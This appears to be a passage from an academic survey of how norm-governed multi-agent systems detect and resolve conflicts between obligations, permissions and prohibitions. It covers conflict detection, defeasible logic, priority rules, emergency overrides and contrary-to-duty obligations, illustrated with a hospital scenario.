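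When *KONT* works out what a set of norms enables agents to do, it assumes that no prohibition interferes with an authorisation, because the set is supposed to be consistent. So a hospital that missed this conflict might conclude that its physicians can safely talk to families in an emergency, even though the ban on doing so was still in force.

The overlap test, by contrast, can report conflicts that never occur. Suppose the hospital authorises physicians to use paper charts when the server is down, and forbids paper charts to anyone who is logged in. Logically, *server_down* and *logged_in* can both be true, so the test reports a conflict. But if nobody can be logged in while the server is down, the two norms are never in force together, and adding that fact removes the false alarm. Facts about the hospital also help the entailment test detect conflicts that it would otherwise miss.

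### Finding indirect conflicts

The two norms about the family at least concern the same act. In an indirect conflict the acts differ, and the program has to know how they are related. Kollingbaum and colleagues let the designer state such relationships as axioms of the form

act → act₁ ∧ … ∧ actₙ

which means that doing the act on the left amounts to doing all the acts on the right. If a norm applies to the act on the left, the program transfers it to each act on the right and checks the results for conflicts.

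In the earlier example, a physician must consult an outside specialist but must not disclose patient data to outsiders. The designer adds the axiom consult_outside → describe_symptoms ∧ disclose_data. The program turns the obligation to consult into obligations to describe the symptoms and to disclose data, and the obligation to disclose conflicts with the ban. The program can follow a chain of several axioms in the same way.

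A similar axiom covers delegation, where the norm passes to another agent along with the task. A staff physician who must inform a family may hand the task to an outside physician whom the hospital has forbidden to disclose anything. The outside physician then faces a conflict without having been party to the original obligation. Kollingbaum and colleagues note that the program also needs a way to detect loops, as when two physicians keep handing the same task to each other.

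However, their rule for transferring norms treats prohibitions like obligations, which makes it too broad in the same way as Glavaničová and Pascucci's definition. For example, a ban on consulting specialists does not forbid describing symptoms to other people. As written, the rule would also wrongly imply a conflict between a duty to inform the family and a ban on informing them by email. The program could avoid this by transferring only obligations and permissions along an axiom.

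The designer can use an ontology, a structured description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relationships between them, instead of writing axioms one by one. Santos and colleagues describe the Conflict Checker, a Java program by da Silva and Zahn (2014) that uses an ontology to rewrite norms in a common form and then checks whether they overlap. One of the five relationships it supports, *inhabit*, links an entity to an environment, so that norms for the environment also apply to the entity. In a hospital, the ontology might record that outside physicians work in the emergency department. The program could then detect a conflict between a department-wide ban and a permission for outside physicians, even though the two norms are addressed to different parties.

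Dos Santos and da Silva (2018), in *A Novel Tool for Detecting Indirect Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, also use a domain ontology to infer that different elements of two norms are related. All such tools depend on what the designer thought to include. Santos and Silva (2016), in *Identifying Indirect Normative Conflicts using the WordNet Database*, try to find relationships the designer has not declared by searching WordNet, a general database of English words and how their meanings are related.

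WordNet should help with vocabulary. It classes a surgeon as a kind of doctor, so a program could work out that a rule for doctors applies to surgeons. WordNet is less likely to reveal that unconscious patients cannot sign forms, or that consulting a specialist involves disclosing data. Someone who knows the hospital has to supply such facts about how it works.

### Why designers cannot check everything in advance

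Checking norms at design time, before the system is in use, gives people time to work out a good repair. This works well for a fixed list of norms. But many norms come into force only as a result of agents' actions, which the designer does not know in advance.

*Distributed Norm Management in Regulated Multi-Agent Systems* (Gaertner, Garcia-Camino and colleagues, 2007) gives an example from an online marketplace. Jules, a client, owes £400 for 350 kilograms of copper, and Rod, a warehouse manager, is forbidden to deliver anything to Jules. There is no conflict until Jules pays, which obliges Rod to deliver the copper. The ban belongs to the delivery activity and the payment to another, so inspecting either activity alone would not reveal the conflict.

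The hospital has the same difficulty. A patient asks at reception for confidential communications, and from then on physicians on the ward must not discuss the case with colleagues. Later, a public emergency obliges them to consult colleagues about every patient. Whether the physicians face a conflict depends on which patients, if any, requested confidentiality.

To find out how hard it is to rule out such conflicts, Gaertner and colleagues translate the norms into a coloured Petri net. This is a diagram of places connected by transitions, in which tokens carrying data move from place to place. Each place represents an activity, and its tokens include the norms in force there. A conflict exists when a place contains both an obligation and a prohibition whose contents unify.

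Checking a single arrangement of tokens, or following one fixed sequence of arrangements, takes only polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But autonomous agents can act in many different orders, so the designer needs to know whether any possible sequence leads to a conflict, which is the reachability problem for Petri nets. Gaertner and colleagues cite a result that this problem is NP-complete for ordinary Petri nets, which, if anything, understates the difficulty for unrestricted ones. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Gaertner and colleagues conclude that designers cannot expect to guarantee freedom from conflict in advance.

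This result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that any particular hospital's rules are too complicated to check. Gaertner and colleagues suggest that some restricted kinds of net, such as those without cycles, may be manageable. Because a single arrangement is easy to check, a hospital can also compromise by listing the situations it most worries about, such as a medical emergency, a server failure, and both at once, and checking the norms that would be in force in each. This would have exposed the conflict over consent. However, it guarantees nothing about situations that are not on the list, and the list cannot be complete. Twenty facts that can each be true or false allow more than a million combinations, even without considering the order of events.

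### Detecting conflicts as they arise

Gaertner and colleagues therefore propose to check norms while the system is running. Whenever an action creates a new norm, their algorithm compares it with those already in force in the same activity. What happens next depends on the type of norm:

- **Permission.** The algorithm adds it without checking anything.
- **Prohibition of one fully specified act.** The algorithm discards it if an existing obligation requires that act, and otherwise adds it.
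- **Prohibition with variables**, such as a ban on disclosing any patient's data. The algorithm adds it with a list of exceptions, one for each existing obligation that it conflicts with.
- **Obligation.** The algorithm adds it, deletes any fully specified prohibition that conflicts with it, and adds an exception to every conflicting prohibition with variables.

Each new norm requires one pass through the existing norms, so the time grows in proportion to their number. The method keeps one copy of each prohibition and attaches the exceptions to it, so curtailed copies do not multiply.

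The algorithm would let the physician fulfill the obligation to operate on an unconscious patient by adding an exception for that patient to the general ban on operating without consent. Obligations always take precedence under this procedure. Gaertner and colleagues mention that a designer could reverse this, for instance in a system whose agents should not act while norms conflict.

The algorithm as printed does not detect conflicts between permissions and prohibitions. If the hospital permits an outside physician to inform a patient's mother and also forbids the physician to disclose anything, both norms stay in force unchanged. Gaertner and colleagues follow Elhag and co-authors in treating this as an inconsistency rather than a conflict, but they note that the same technique would work if the check used permissions in place of obligations. A hospital that wants families to be informed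 should make that change.

When an obligation lapses at the end of an emergency, the algorithm removes the exceptions that the obligation caused, so the general bans apply in full again. But it apparently keeps no record of the fully specified prohibitions that it deleted. Suppose the hospital has forbidden one named physician to disclose one patient's data to one named outsider, and an emergency obligation requires exactly that disclosure. The algorithm deletes the ban, and the ban does not come back when the obligation lapses. The history that Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman keep would allow the ban to be restored, but only by re-adding every later norm.

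*Distributed norm management for multi-agent systems* (Vasconcelos, García-Camino and colleagues, 2011), a fuller version of this work, gives guarantees that the run-time algorithm is correct and terminates, and a bound on its worst-case running time. It also explains that each activity should manage its own norms because a central store slows the system down when many agents act at once, and the whole system stops if the store fails. A disaster that injures patients may also damage the hospital's servers. An emergency department that kept its own list of norms could still check them if it lost contact with the rest of the hospital.

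The main drawback of run-time detection is that it finds a conflict only once the conflicting norms are in force, which in the hospital may be when the patient is already on the operating table. The algorithm can respond quickly, but only by applying a general preference that somebody chose beforehand. It makes sense to check foreseeable emergencies at design time, when the staff can still discuss them, and to rely on the algorithm for the rest.

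### Conflicts among three or more norms

All the detection methods that Santos and colleagues cover in their survey compare only two norms at a time. They would therefore miss the case of the surgeon who has time for only two of three operations. Such conflicts also arise between norms of different types. Suppose that a patient's mother is at home, and that the hospital gives a physician these instructions during the emergency:

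- inform the patient's mother before the operation;
- do not use the telephone, because the lines are needed for ambulances;
- do not leave the emergency department.

A physician who must inform the mother but may neither telephone nor leave can comply with any two of these three instructions. If only telephoning is banned, the physician can visit her, and if only leaving is banned, the physician can telephone. The physician can also obey both bans by not informing her. But if a telephone call and a visit are the only ways to reach the mother, nobody can comply with all three instructions, and a program that compares them in pairs will not detect the conflict. The axioms of Kollingbaum and colleagues can state that one act involves several others, but not that it requires at least one of two others, so they cannot express the fact that creates this conflict.

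The evacuation scenario that Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman use throughout their paper has a similar structure. A commander must evacuate stranded aid workers, must not share intelligence from a drone, and must not send helicopters out in bad weather. In good weather, the commander's own helicopters can evacuate the workers. In bad weather, the alternative is to ask a second team nearby for help, and that team needs the intelligence. Dropping any one of the three norms would resolve the conflict. A pairwise check could find the conflict only if somebody specified that evacuating the workers in bad weather involves sharing the intelligence.

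Silvestre and da Silva (2016), in *Verifying Conflicts among Multiple Norms in Multi-agent Systems*, designed a program to detect conflicts among several norms. In their example, an agent must wear a red shirt, must not wear red trousers, and must wear a shirt and trousers of the same colour. The program first rewrites every norm as a permission, so the ban on red trousers becomes permission to wear trousers of any other colour. A set of norms conflicts if there is no situation in which the agent can fulfil all of them. The program checks the norms in pairs, then in threes, and so on up to the whole set.

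The number of groups doubles with each additional norm, and fourteen norms form 16,369 groups of two or more. Silvestre and da Silva generated fourteen random norms to test this worst case and describe the time needed as "tremendous", but give no figures. To reduce the work, the program first sorts norms by context, agent and act, and compares only those that agree in all three. Fourteen norms spread over different contexts, agents and acts took far less time.

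Their program may run more checks than necessary. If an agent can fulfil all fourteen norms together, it can also fulfil any selection of them, so a single successful check of the whole set shows that there is no conflict. Checking smaller groups is useful only if that check fails and someone needs to know which norms conflict.

The sorting makes the check feasible, but it also excludes many of the conflicts that an emergency is likely to expose. Informing the mother, using the telephone and leaving the department are three different acts, so the program would put the physician's three instructions into separate groups and never compare them. Silvestre and da Silva say that their program detects only direct conflicts, and they leave indirect ones for later work.

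A satisfiability check of the whole set does not need to sort the norms by act. It puts the obedience statements of all the norms together with the relevant facts about the domain, and a program called a solver then looks for a situation in which everything on the list is true. For the physician, the list is:

1. inform
2. ¬telephone
3. ¬leave
4. inform → (telephone ∨ leave)

Lines 1 and 4 imply that the physician telephones or leaves, which contradicts lines 2 and 3, so the solver finds no such situation. This procedure essentially implements Hill's full definition of a conflict, and it works for any number of norms. A permission adds no obedience statement, so the designer has to test it separately by assuming that the agent uses it.

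The same kind of check applies to SLEEC rules, which set out social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements for robots and care systems. Suppose one rule requires a care robot to call a nurse within two minutes of a patient's fall, and another requires it to ask the patient first and wait five minutes for an answer before calling anyone. If a patient falls and does not answer, the robot cannot follow both rules. To find this conflict, a designer must include the fall and the patient's silence among the facts, because otherwise the solver can satisfy both rules with a scenario in which nobody falls.

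## Deciding which norm prevails

Once a program has found a conflict, someone has to decide which norm prevails. The program by Vasconcelos and his co-authors, for instance, can curtail either the permission or the prohibition, but it needs a policy for choosing between them. Lawyers have long used three such policies, and most computational methods start from them.

### The three classical rules

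Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences*, list the rules under their Latin names:

- **Higher authority (*lex superior*).** A norm from a higher source prevails over one from a lower source, as federal law does over state law.
- **More specific (*lex specialis*).** A norm for particular circumstances prevails over one that applies more generally.
- **Later (*lex posterior*).** A newer norm prevails over an older one.

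These rules barely help resolve the conflict over consent. The hospital issued both the commitment to operate in an emergency and the ban on operating without consent, so neither has higher authority. Neither norm is more specific, because some emergency patients can consent and some patients who have not consented are not in an emergency. Recency is the only rule that decides between them, and its answer is arbitrary. If the hospital reworded its consent policy more recently than its emergency plan, the ban prevails and physicians must not operate on unconscious patients.

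Preferring the more specific norm works better for the outside physician who may inform a patient's mother but must not disclose patient data. Informing the mother is one way of disclosing data, so the permission is narrower than the ban and prevails as an exception to it. The ban still covers disclosure to anyone else, which is presumably what the hospital intended.

A hospital is not logically required to adopt any of these rules. Carpentier's *Kelsen on Derogation and Normative Conflicts* reports that Hans Kelsen held late in his career that two valid norms can conflict, and that the law can settle the conflict only if it contains a rule for doing so, such as *lex posterior*. A hospital that wants a program to apply such a rule has to adopt it first.

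### When the rules disagree

Suppose a hospital issues this permission in January: "In an emergency, physicians may inform a patient's family." In March, after a privacy complaint, it adds a ban: "Physicians must not share patient data without the patient's consent." During an emergency in April, a physician wants to call the family of an unconscious patient.

The March ban prevails if the newer norm takes precedence, but the January permission prevails if the more specific one does, since informing the family is one kind of sharing. Ranking the norms by their issuers' authority doesn't resolve the conflict if the same office issued both. If the hospital's board issued the ban and the head of the emergency department issued the permission, the ban prevails under that ranking.

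Lawyers' standard answer to this kind of case is the specialty principle. Martínez Ventura, in *Treatment of the Specialty Principle (Lex Especialis Derogat Legi Generali)*, describes it as letting an earlier special rule prevail over a later general one. On that view the physician may call the family. But *El principio lex specialis* (2024), a critical study in Spanish, warns that lawyers tend to use the principle uncritically, and the hospital's norms show one reason for care. The January permission is narrower in the act it covers but not in its condition, because *emergency* does not entail ¬*consent*. To make it narrower in both respects, the hospital would have to limit it to emergency patients who cannot consent.

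Ranking norms by authority can also give a different result from ranking them by specificity. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, Charlie, the immigrant son of an Italian, applies to join the Italian army under a 1992 law. The army rejects him under an article of the constitution, which is the higher source. Nobody disputes the facts or the wording of either norm, so his lawyer can only argue about priority. The lawyer claims that the 1992 law should prevail because it expressly covers foreigners who enlist to obtain citizenship.

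A program that gave all three rules equal weight would find that the January permission overrides the March ban and that the ban overrides the permission. The hospital therefore has to rank the rules as well as the norms, for example by applying authority first, then specificity, and recency only if the other two don't resolve the conflict.

### Norms that hold unless an exception defeats them

Unlike classical logic, defeasible reasoning allows a new fact to remove a conclusion already drawn. A norm applies by default, but the reasoner withdraws any conclusion drawn from it on learning of an exception.

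Governatori and colleagues use defeasible logic, which contains facts and three kinds of rule. A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. A defeasible rule (⇒) supports its conclusion unless contrary evidence defeats it. A defeater (⇝) can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. A superiority relation (>) specifies which rule prevails when two rules have opposite conclusions. It must not contain cycles, so two rules cannot each outrank the other.

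The emergency exception takes two defeasible rules and a ranking:

r₁: ¬consent ⇒ ¬may_inform

r₂: emergency ⇒ may_inform

r₂ > r₁

Suppose that there is an emergency and the patient has not consented. If no strict rule or fact settles the matter, the program accepts *may_inform* when two conditions hold:

1. At least one rule for *may_inform* applies. Here r₂ applies.
2. Every rule against *may_inform* either does not apply or loses to a rule for it that does. Here r₁ applies, but it loses to r₂.

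The physician may therefore inform the family. Outside an emergency, r₂ does not apply, so the ban holds. If the hospital had not ranked the rules, the program would derive neither *may_inform* nor ¬*may_inform* in the emergency.

This exception is too broad. A patient who is awake and refuses has not consented either, so r₂ would let the physician call the family against the patient's wishes. The hospital can add a rule r₃ (refuses ⇒ ¬may_inform) and rank it above r₂. The original ban then applies again to patients who refuse, while the exception still covers unconscious patients.

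Replacing r₂ with the defeater emergency ⇝ may_inform amounts to granting only a weak permission. The program can no longer derive that the physician may not inform the family, but it also cannot derive that the physician may.

Governatori and colleagues study what someone can achieve by changing only the ranking of the rules, as Charlie's lawyer tries to do. Like the lawyer, a physician cannot rewrite the rules but can argue about which one prevails. Some conclusions cannot be reached under any ranking. For example, if there is no emergency, no ranking of r₁ and r₂ allows the physician to inform the family without consent. Revising the conclusions by changing only the ranking is NP-complete in general, so a large rule book may be hard to analyse.

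### Deriving priorities from inheritance

Defeasible logic takes the ranking of norms as an input. In *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) try to derive the ranking from the logic of obligation. Their calculus records what one person or institution has said and when, and infers from this what the speaker currently holds to be obligatory, optional or forbidden.

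The inferences rest on inheritance, the rule from standard deontic logic by which an obligation extends to whatever it entails. It has different consequences for each type of norm:

- **Obligations** extend to more general acts. A physician who must telephone the family must contact the family.
- **Prohibitions** extend to more specific acts. A physician who must not share patient data must not share it with the family.
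- **Optional acts** are ones that the agent may do or leave undone. If contacting the family is optional, more general acts are not forbidden and more specific ones are not obligatory.

Each inference is defeasible. A later, contradictory statement about a suitably related act cancels it in situations where both statements apply.

Olson and colleagues argue that the duty to inform the family does not conflict with the ban on informing them by email. The obligation extends only to more general acts, so it never required an email. A preference for the more specific norm would let the ban prevail for emails, but they call this preference a "red herring" because it appears to resolve a conflict where there was none.

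If the prohibition is the more general norm, the conflict is real. Suppose physicians must not share patient data but must inform families. If the hospital issued the duty later, it creates an exception to the ban, which otherwise stands. If the ban came later, it overrides the duty wherever both apply. Seven of the paper's twelve theorems concern real contradictions, and the later norm prevails in all seven. The other five cover pairs that do not conflict under inheritance.

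This result depends on a weak reading of permission. If a hospital announces that sharing records with colleagues is optional, it follows in the calculus only that sharing records with colleagues, or anything more general, is not forbidden. Staff would probably take the announcement to cover every colleague. On their reading, a ban on sharing records with one particular colleague contradicts the general permission, and letting the more specific norm prevail is a sensible way to resolve the conflict. Olson and colleagues limit their claim to readers who find inheritance plausible.

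The calculus also does not represent authority, because it handles only one speaker at a time. A hospital subject to both federal law and its own board's rules would need a separate method to combine them.

### Norms that change while an agent plans

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, adapt the idea for a program that acts on people's changing instructions. In their example, Karli first forbids the program to share her medical records, then lets it tell her husband about her prescriptions after she marries, and later requires it to share her health conditions with her children. Before carrying out a plan, the program checks whether Karli currently considers the act permissible. If she has given no instructions, it can assume either that everything is forbidden or that everything is allowed. The first assumption is safer for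 private data.

The program treats obligations as permissions. Karli's instruction to inform her children only lifts the prohibition on contacting them if a plan to do so comes up. It doesn't cause the program to contact them. A hospital could use such a program to stop improper disclosures, but not to make sure that anyone performs an operation.

Permissions are stronger here than in the 2024 calculus. A permission to share records covers every way of sharing them, so it does conflict with a narrower ban. The four theorems give these results, where "permission" includes obligations:

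| How the acts compare | Permission issued later | Prohibition issued later |
|---|---|---|
| Same act | permission prevails | prohibition prevails |
| Permission covers a narrower act | permission prevails, as an exception | prohibition prevails |
| Prohibition covers a narrower act | prohibition prevails, as an exception | prohibition prevails, as an exception |
| Acts overlap only in part | prohibition prevails in the overlap | prohibition prevails in the overlap |

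This stronger kind of permission prevails over a prohibition only if it is later and no broader. A narrower prohibition always prevails, whichever norm came first, and the conflict between the two is real. The more specific norm therefore sometimes prevails because it is more specific, so the 2024 conclusion does not apply to this kind of permission.

### Whether the March ban erases the January permission

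Under these theorems, the physician who wants to call an unconscious patient's family in April may not do so. There is an emergency and no consent, so both norms are active. Informing the family is a kind of sharing patient data, so the ban covers everything that the permission covers. The ban is also the later norm, so it defeats the permission.

The permission still applies to emergency patients who have consented, because the March ban does not cover them. But the hospital needed the permission for patients who have not consented. Limiting the January permission to patients who cannot consent would not make it prevail over the ban. A lawyer would consider the limited permission more specific, but the program compares only the acts when it decides which norm is narrower. It uses the conditions only to determine whether each norm is active.

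The hospital could fix this by reissuing the January permission in April. The permission would then be later as well as narrower than the ban, so it would create an exception. This works only if the program records the missing consent as a condition of the ban. If a modeller instead makes it part of the forbidden act, the ban covers "unconsented sharing". Informing the family may happen with or without consent, so the two acts overlap only in part, and the prohibition prevails whichever norm came later. Reissuing the permission in the same words would then have no effect, and the hospital would have to permit informing the family *without consent*.

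The 2024 calculus also gives the March ban priority, so both systems contradict the lawyers' rule. The difference makes some sense, because Olson and colleagues model one person who changes her mind. If Karli forbids all sharing after making an exception for her children, she may well mean to withdraw the exception. But whoever drafted the hospital's ban in March may never have read the January permission, so the order of the two documents is weak evidence of what the hospital wants.

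Olson and colleagues tested their rules in SocialBot, a dialogue program that learns users' preferences and whom it may tell about them. In one test, a user called Plato says that he likes juice and soda, forbids sharing his preferences about drinks with Socrates, and permits sharing his preferences about juice. Socrates then asks what Plato likes, and the correct reply is that SocialBot cannot say. SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 synthetic dialogues. The researchers labelled the correct replies themselves, so the test mainly shows that the program applies the theory faithfully and leaves open whether people who give such instructions mean them as the theory assumes.

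### The pull towards prohibition

eFLINT, a language for writing norms that computers can process, also favours prohibitions, which it treats as the absence of permission. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) notes that the language has no explicit way to set priorities, but that its rules implicitly put prohibitions above permissions. Anyone who writes the hospital's norms in eFLINT therefore adopts this priority, perhaps without noticing.

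One argument for this default comes from *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), which tests agents built on language models with contradictory sources. When one source forbids an irreversible act, such as deleting records, and another of equal standing requires it, the paper recommends following the prohibition, because an agent can usually still act later if it waits but often cannot undo the harm if it acts. The benchmark itself records which source the agent follows and does not count either choice as correct. The paper also reports, as a warning, that generic wording about precedence moved results by 62 points. An agent whose choices shift that much with a general phrase does not have a dependable policy for settling conflicts.

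The argument for waiting holds for deleting records but not for operating on a patient who needs surgery within the hour, because in that case waiting is the choice that nobody can undo. A default in favour of prohibitions therefore suits the hospital's rules about data better than its rules about surgery.

### Keeping a consistent set of norms

Some methods resolve all the conflicts together by keeping a set of norms that do not conflict. The method in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) chooses this set before the agent starts work, so that the agent need not reason about norms later. It borrows from argumentation theory, the study of which arguments one can reasonably accept when some attack others. Each norm is treated as an argument, and two conflicting norms attack each other.

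The program draws a point for each norm and a line between any two that conflict. It then colours the points so that conflicting norms never share a colour. It scores each colour, for example by counting the conflicts that the chosen priority rule settles in favour of that colour's norms. It keeps the norms with the best-scoring colour and drops the rest.

Suppose the hospital has two emergency duties, to operate and to inform the family, and two bans, on operating without consent and on sharing data without consent. Each duty conflicts with one ban, and the hospital wants both duties to prevail. If the program gives the duties one colour and the bans another, it keeps the duties. But it chooses the colours without regard to priority, and another valid colouring groups the duty to operate with the ban on sharing, and the duty to inform with the ban on operating. Each colour then contains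 one norm that should prevail and one that should not. The program might keep the duty to inform and the ban on operating, so that physicians must inform families but may not operate without consent.

Joyce has a variant that adds back any dropped norm that conflicts with none of those kept, but this does not help here, since each dropped norm conflicts with one that the program kept. Even the better colouring has a serious drawback, because it removes the ban on operating without consent on ordinary days as well as in an emergency. Joyce's more advanced variants reduce this problem by curtailing the losing norms instead of dropping them.

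The method can use any of the three classical rules to score the colours, but Joyce's printed formula for *lex posterior* favours the earlier norm instead of the later one, so it would choose the January permission over the March ban. Reversing the inequality corrects this. In Joyce's experiments with 16 norms and randomly placed conflicts, the method kept more norms than random removal did. However, the number of norms kept is not a very useful measure for a hospital, because losing the duty to operate matters more than losing several minor rules.

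*Coco* (Ajmeri, Jiang and colleagues, 2016) resolves conflicts only once the commitments are in force. In its example, Bob has committed to being at work during business hours and to taking his ward Alice to a paediatrician if she falls ill. These commitments conflict only when Alice falls ill during business hours. A separate rule makes caring for a sick child dominant over work. The program collects the commitments in force, finds those that Bob cannot fulfil together, and keeps the largest set it can in which no commitment conflicts with another or loses to a dominant one. Bob's commitment to his employer applies again the next day.

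The program ranks particular commitments rather than general norms, so it can rank the surgeon's commitments to two patients. Both commitments come from the same norm, so Joyce's diagram would show a single point and no conflict. *Coco* treats them as separate instances of that norm. The hospital could add a rule that the commitment to the patient with less time left dominates. Ajmeri and colleagues use a similar rule for Alice, in which the nearer guardian's commitment dominates.

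If the hospital has no such rule, the program returns two answers. The surgeon operates on A in one and on B in the other. The program uses answer-set programming, in which a solver computes every consistent set of conclusions that the rules support. Ajmeri and colleagues prove that all the answers select the same commitments exactly when the available rules settle every conflict between commitments in force, so more than one selection means that a priority is missing.

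*Coco* is also more lenient towards the surgeon than *KONT* and *Desen*. It does not count failure to fulfil a dominated commitment as a violation, so a surgeon who saves the more urgent patient has complied with the whole set of commitments. This seems fairer to the surgeon, but the hospital loses its record of the staff shortage.

Both methods have limits in the hospital case. *Coco* handles only commitments, so a modeller would have to restate prohibitions as commitments to refrain. It also leaves authority, recency and cycles of dominance to future work. Each of Joyce's lines connects only two norms, and *Coco*'s formal test for conflicts compares only two at a time, so neither would detect the three-way conflict between informing the mother, keeping off the telephone and staying in the department.

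### Conflicts that nobody foresaw

A common objection to all these methods is that a priority order settles only the conflicts its author foresaw. Forty norms form 780 pairs, and nobody is likely to consider each one. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a thesis on agents that learn to follow norms, points out that designers often have to write norms by hand. Identifying exceptions may be even harder, since designers must find the reasons that switch a norm off and the further reasons that reinstate it.

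General rules such as *lex posterior*, under which the later norm prevails, can resolve conflicts between norms that nobody has compared, but they may do so for the wrong reason. The drafter of the March ban may have been thinking of journalists or insurers. A program that applies *lex posterior* in effect treats the ban as if its drafter had decided that it should prevail in an emergency, even though the ban doesn't mention emergencies.

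A complete ranking has a similar problem, because someone still has to foresee how each norm's classification will affect decisions in an emergency. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system for running language-model agents that includes an experimental component for settling norm conflicts. The component places every norm in one of fourteen tiers, with ethical norms at the top, followed by legal, professional and safety norms, and aesthetic ones at the bottom. The higher tier prevails, and within a tier a requirement outranks a recommendation. If the hospital classifies the need for consent as a legal norm and the duty to operate as a professional one, the unconscious patient goes untreated. If it classifies both as ethical requirements, none of the component's six axioms appears to rank one above the other.

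Alcaraz proposes an algorithm that extracts the reasons for and against applying a norm, so designers do not have to list them all. This could work well for everyday exceptions, but emergencies are rare, so the algorithm will have few examples of the exceptions that matter most here.

A priority order over norms need not cover every conflict, provided that the program can detect when the order doesn't settle one. Ajmeri and colleagues chose a partial order, which leaves some pairs of norms unranked, because changing commitments and unforeseen conflicts may make a complete order infeasible. When *Coco* returns two answers, or defeasible logic returns none, the program can refer the question to a person. Deciding a real case with the facts at hand is easier than imagining every case beforehand.

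This reply works less well when there is no time to ask anyone, and it does not help with the March ban, where the order produces a definite result that the hospital probably does not want. A hospital could catch many such cases by having a program apply all three classical rules whenever it issues a norm and flag any disagreement between them. In March, the program would report that the new ban is later than the January permission but more general, and prompt the drafter to say whether the ban should apply in emergencies, weeks before the patient arrives. This check would miss conflicts that arise only from what patients and physicians later do, such as when a patient requests confidentiality at reception.

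## Emergency override with later accountability

A hospital that cannot foresee every conflict can let its physicians override a prohibition in an emergency. The prohibition still applies, so a physician who breaks it must justify or repair the breach afterwards. An override differs in this way from an exception, where the prohibition does not cover the case and nobody breaches it.

### What each leaves behind

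Kafalı and colleagues do not use these two labels, but *KONT* includes the ban on disclosing patient data in two versions that illustrate the difference:

p(physician, hospital, ¬emergency, disclose)

p(physician, hospital, true, disclose)

Suppose that during the emergency a physician tells a mother that her unconscious son is in surgery. The upper version exempts emergencies, so the ban is not in force and the physician has nothing to explain. The lower version has no exception, so the physician has violated the ban. A violation is final, so it stays on record even if everyone agrees that the physician was right to tell her.

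| | Exception | Override |
|---|---|---|
| The ban during the emergency | not in force | in force, and violated |
| Who must report | nobody, unless another norm requires it | the physician, to the hospital |
| What a later dispute is about | whether there was an emergency | whether the emergency justified the breach |
| Who can face a sanction | the physician, if there was no emergency | the physician, if the breach was unjustified or unreported |

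The exception is easier on the physician, but as written it covers far too much. A physician who gives the patient's name to a newspaper during the emergency has not breached the ban either. The hospital could narrow the exception, but only if someone thinks of this case beforehand. With an override, the hospital can afterwards judge telling the newspaper differently from telling the mother.

The HIPAA waiver falls between the two, since it lifts the penalty but not the rule.

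An override also depends on the hospital's ability to hold its users accountable. *KONT* mentions that this would be difficult with physicians from abroad, whose credentials might not be valid there. An outside physician with credentials for one week may also have little to fear from a review a month later. For such staff, a hospital has reason to prefer narrow exceptions and enforced access restrictions to an override.

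### Duties that follow a breach

An override needs a norm that applies only once somebody has broken another norm, which logicians call a contrary-to-duty obligation. *Severity-sensitive norm-governed multi-agent planning* (Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum, 2017) repeats a well-known example about holiday cottages, in which there must be no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white. An owner who puts up a white fence breaks the first rule but follows the second.

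Gasparini and his co-authors write O(q | p) for an obligation to achieve q that applies wherever p holds. Let d stand for "the physician discloses the patient's data" and r for "the physician files a disclosure report". The hospital's ban and its reporting duty are then:

O(¬d | ⊤)

O(r | d)

The symbol ⊤ stands for something that is always true, like the antecedent "true" in *KONT*. In *KONT*'s notation, the reporting duty would be c(physician, hospital, disclose, report).

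Such a duty can also specify the next best alternative to compliance. In the paper's main scenario, drones, helicopters and boats guard a harbour. At least one of them must intercept any unauthorised vessel, and if none does, somebody must report the vessel to headquarters.

Reporting a breach does not make it acceptable. A physician who gossips about a patient and promptly files a report has complied with O(r | d) but still deserves a sanction. The hospital therefore needs a separate standard for judging breaches, which it can apply only afterwards. As Gasparini and colleagues point out, authorities impose sanctions after assessing the context, so an agent deciding what to do knows only that some violations are more severe than others.

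### Chisholm's puzzle

Standard deontic logic has trouble with even this simple pair of duties. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed why in 1963, with four sentences about a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. A hospital version runs as follows:

1. The physician ought not to disclose the patient's data.
2. It ought to be that if the physician does not disclose the data, the physician files no disclosure report.
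3. If the physician discloses the data, the physician ought to file a disclosure report.
4. The physician discloses the data.

These sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. A good translation into logic should preserve both features. The most literal one keeps "ought" where each sentence has it:

1. O(¬d)
2. O(¬d → ¬r)
3. d → O(r)
4. d

Lines 1 and 2 imply O(¬r) by principle K, so the physician ought not to file a report. Lines 3 and 4 imply O(r), so the physician ought to file one. By principle D, O(r) rules out O(¬r), so the description of an ordinary breach is contradictory.

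One can avoid the contradiction by moving the "ought" in line 2 or line 3, but then at least one line becomes redundant:

| Line 2 | Line 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(¬d → ¬r) | d → O(r) | contradiction |
| ¬d → O(¬r) | d → O(r) | line 2 follows from line 4 |
| O(¬d → ¬r) | O(d → r) | line 3 follows from line 1 |
| ¬d → O(¬r) | O(d → r) | line 2 follows from line 4, and line 3 from line 1 |

The new line 2 follows from line 4 because in classical logic a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. The physician has disclosed the data, so any conditional that begins "if the physician does not disclose" is true. The new line 3 follows from line 1 by inheritance, since ¬d entails d → r.

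The redundancy shows that the translation has lost the sense of the rule. If a ban on disclosure implies O(d → r), by the same reasoning it implies O(d → ¬r), and also an obligation that if the physician discloses the data, the physician sells it. The ban supports every instruction about what to do after a breach equally well, so it gives no guidance. The result is worse in the third row of the table, where lines 1 and 2 still imply O(¬r), so a physician who has disclosed the data would have a duty not to report it. In the second row, O(¬d) and O(r) combine by aggregation into a duty to report a disclosure without having made one.

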